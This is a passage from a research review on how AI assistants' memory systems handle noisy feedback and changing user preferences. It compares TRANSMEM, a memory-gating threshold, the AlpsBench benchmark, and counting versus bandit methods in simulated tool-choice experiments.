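*TRANSMEM* (2026) waits for more evidence before recording a changed preference. If a message is about a familiar topic but mentions unfamiliar things, the system adds it to a list of possible changes. Once the list reaches a set length, a language model compares it with older facts about the user. For each change the model finds, the system keeps the old preference and records the new one, the reason for the change and the date from which the new one applies.

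Waiting should prevent some over-updating, but the length of the list is only a rough measure of evidence. One bad week could fill the list, while the system might not record a change after a clear statement such as "I eat meat again" until other messages arrive.

On PersonaMem, a benchmark with long user histories, *TRANSMEM* scored about 2 to 5 points higher overall than the next-best memory system tested. Its lead was smaller on questions about how preferences had changed. With the smaller model and shorter histories, it answered 62% of these correctly, compared with 61% for the next-best system and 55% for a model with no memory of the user. Its higher overall score is weak evidence that it tracks changes in preferences better.

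A memory with limited space also has to decide which facts to keep. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback*, set a threshold for this. Let b be the benefit of storing a fact that proves useful, s the loss from storing a useless one, and m the loss from discarding one that the assistant later needs. The assistant should store the fact if its probability of being useful is at least

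s / (b + s + m)

If b and s are both 1 and m is 3, the threshold is 20%. This is the same rule as the evidence threshold, with s in place of A and b + m in place of H.

That probability is hard to learn. If the assistant discards a fact, it never finds out whether the fact would have helped. If it stores the fact and never uses it, the fact may be useless or may not have been needed yet. Ji and colleagues therefore start with patterns learned from other users, then store some uncertain facts for the current user to see whether they get used. Learning from the individual seems to matter. In one of their datasets, a classifier trained on a user's own facts ranked a useful fact above a useless one about 76% of the time, compared with 62% for a classifier trained on other people's.

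Their measure of usefulness has a drawback when preferences change. A fact counts as useful if the assistant later retrieves it and a language model judges that it helped with the reply. A mistaken note that the person prefers steak will be retrieved whenever they ask about dinner. The language model may reject the note if the conversation shows that it is wrong, but otherwise the note can keep counting as useful.

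Better rules for storing memories would still depend on a model's ability to apply them. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models correctly retain, add or modify memories when given a new conversation. It starts from 2,500 real conversations with chatbots, but a language model wrote the material that calls for an update. The paper reports that even the strongest models hit a performance limit on this task.

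### Noise and drift in the same test

Gan and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of how different methods handle noise and drift. Their simulated users want help from one of six tools in each of ten areas, such as travel or finance. The users usually don't name a tool, and they don't always want their favourite. After choosing a tool, the assistant learns whether the choice was right.

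The simplest method counts how often each tool has succeeded and picks the one with the best record. The second, called a bandit, adds a bonus for tools with little data, so it keeps trying them. The researchers also tested both methods with an override, in which a language model checks whether the user has named a tool and, if so, picks that tool. Another method gives a language model the full record of successes and lets it choose.

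Each method made 500 choices for each of 50 users. In the noise condition, 20% of the feedback was reversed. In the sparse condition, half of the feedback was missing. In the drift condition, every user got new preferences after round 250. The table shows the average number of wrong choices (the regret), followed by the final accuracy on new requests.

| Method | Clean feedback | Noise | Sparse feedback | Drift |
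|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with full record | 339; 32.6% | 360; 27.9% | 355; 30.9% | 357; 29.4% |
| Counting | 328; 33.5% | 352; 30.4% | 344; 33.4% | 376; 17.9% |
| Bandit | 280; 37.6% | 353; 30.0% | 325; 36.8% | 329; 34.6% |
| Counting with override | 292; 42.2% | 324; 36.7% | 309; 42.8% | 334; 29.6% |
| Bandit with override | 262; 45.6% | 322; 37.4% | 306; 42.8% | 304; 41.6% |

Counting suits noise better than drift. With the override, counting lost 5.5 points of accuracy under noise and 12.6 under drift, because it kept using records from before the change. The bandit lost more under noise (8.2 points) than under drift (4.0). It made 30 fewer wrong choices than counting with clean feedback, but only 2 fewer with noise. Without the override, the bandit did very slightly worse than counting under noise but was almost twice as accurate after drift.

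In this test, the bandit lost most of its advantage when feedback was noisy, but counting did badly when preferences changed. If a designer didn't know which condition to expect, the bandit would be the better choice because it explores.

Noise did more harm than missing feedback because it shrinks the apparent difference between two tools' success rates. If 20% of the feedback is reversed, that difference falls to 60% of its true size, and the assistant needs about 2.8 times (1/0.6²) as much feedback to tell the tools apart. If half the feedback is missing, it needs only twice as many rounds.

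The override may also have caused some over-updating. When a user names a tool, the system obeys and then counts the success as evidence of their usual preference. A tool used successfully only once, because the user named it, therefore gets a perfect record. This may be why, in the main experiment, the counting method's ranking of tools matched users' true preferences less closely with the override (a correlation of 0.29) than without it (0.40). An assistant could avoid the problem by obeying the request without counting the result.

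The researchers tested each condition separately, so the results don't show how well any method can tell noise from drift when both are present. They reversed feedback at random, which leaves out the runs of lapses that make a bad week look like a changed preference. The drift was also sudden and affected everything at once. None of the methods discounted old evidence, so an obvious next test is a version of counting that does.

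### Matching policies to actions

The table suggests a starting point for each kind of action when the assistant can't ask.

| Action | Policy | Error it still permits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving tonight's request | Obey it, but keep it out of the standing preference | Missing a change that the person expresses one evening at a time | Argument |
| Planning a weekly menu | Adapt partly, and adjust as evidence arrives | Serious harm if even one wrong dinner matters | Arithmetic with assumed losses |
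| Making frequent, cheap choices, such as which tool to use | Explore occasionally and learn from corrections | Learning from mistaken feedback | Experiments with simulated users |
| Changing a lasting note about the person | Wait for several signals and keep the old entry | Delay after a clear announcement | Argument, with weak support from a benchmark |
| Cancelling something that is hard to get back | Pause it first, and require more evidence to cancel | Repeated pauses that amount to cancelling | Argument |
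| Making an indivisible choice at a deadline | Use the threshold rule | One whole mistake | Argument |

The experimental support is strongest for frequent, low-stakes choices. Assistants that kept learning after a change did better in both Gan's and Liang's simulations, though the feedback came from simulated users. *SPRInG* used real people's writing over time, but nobody had asked those people which differences in their writing reflected changes in what they wanted.
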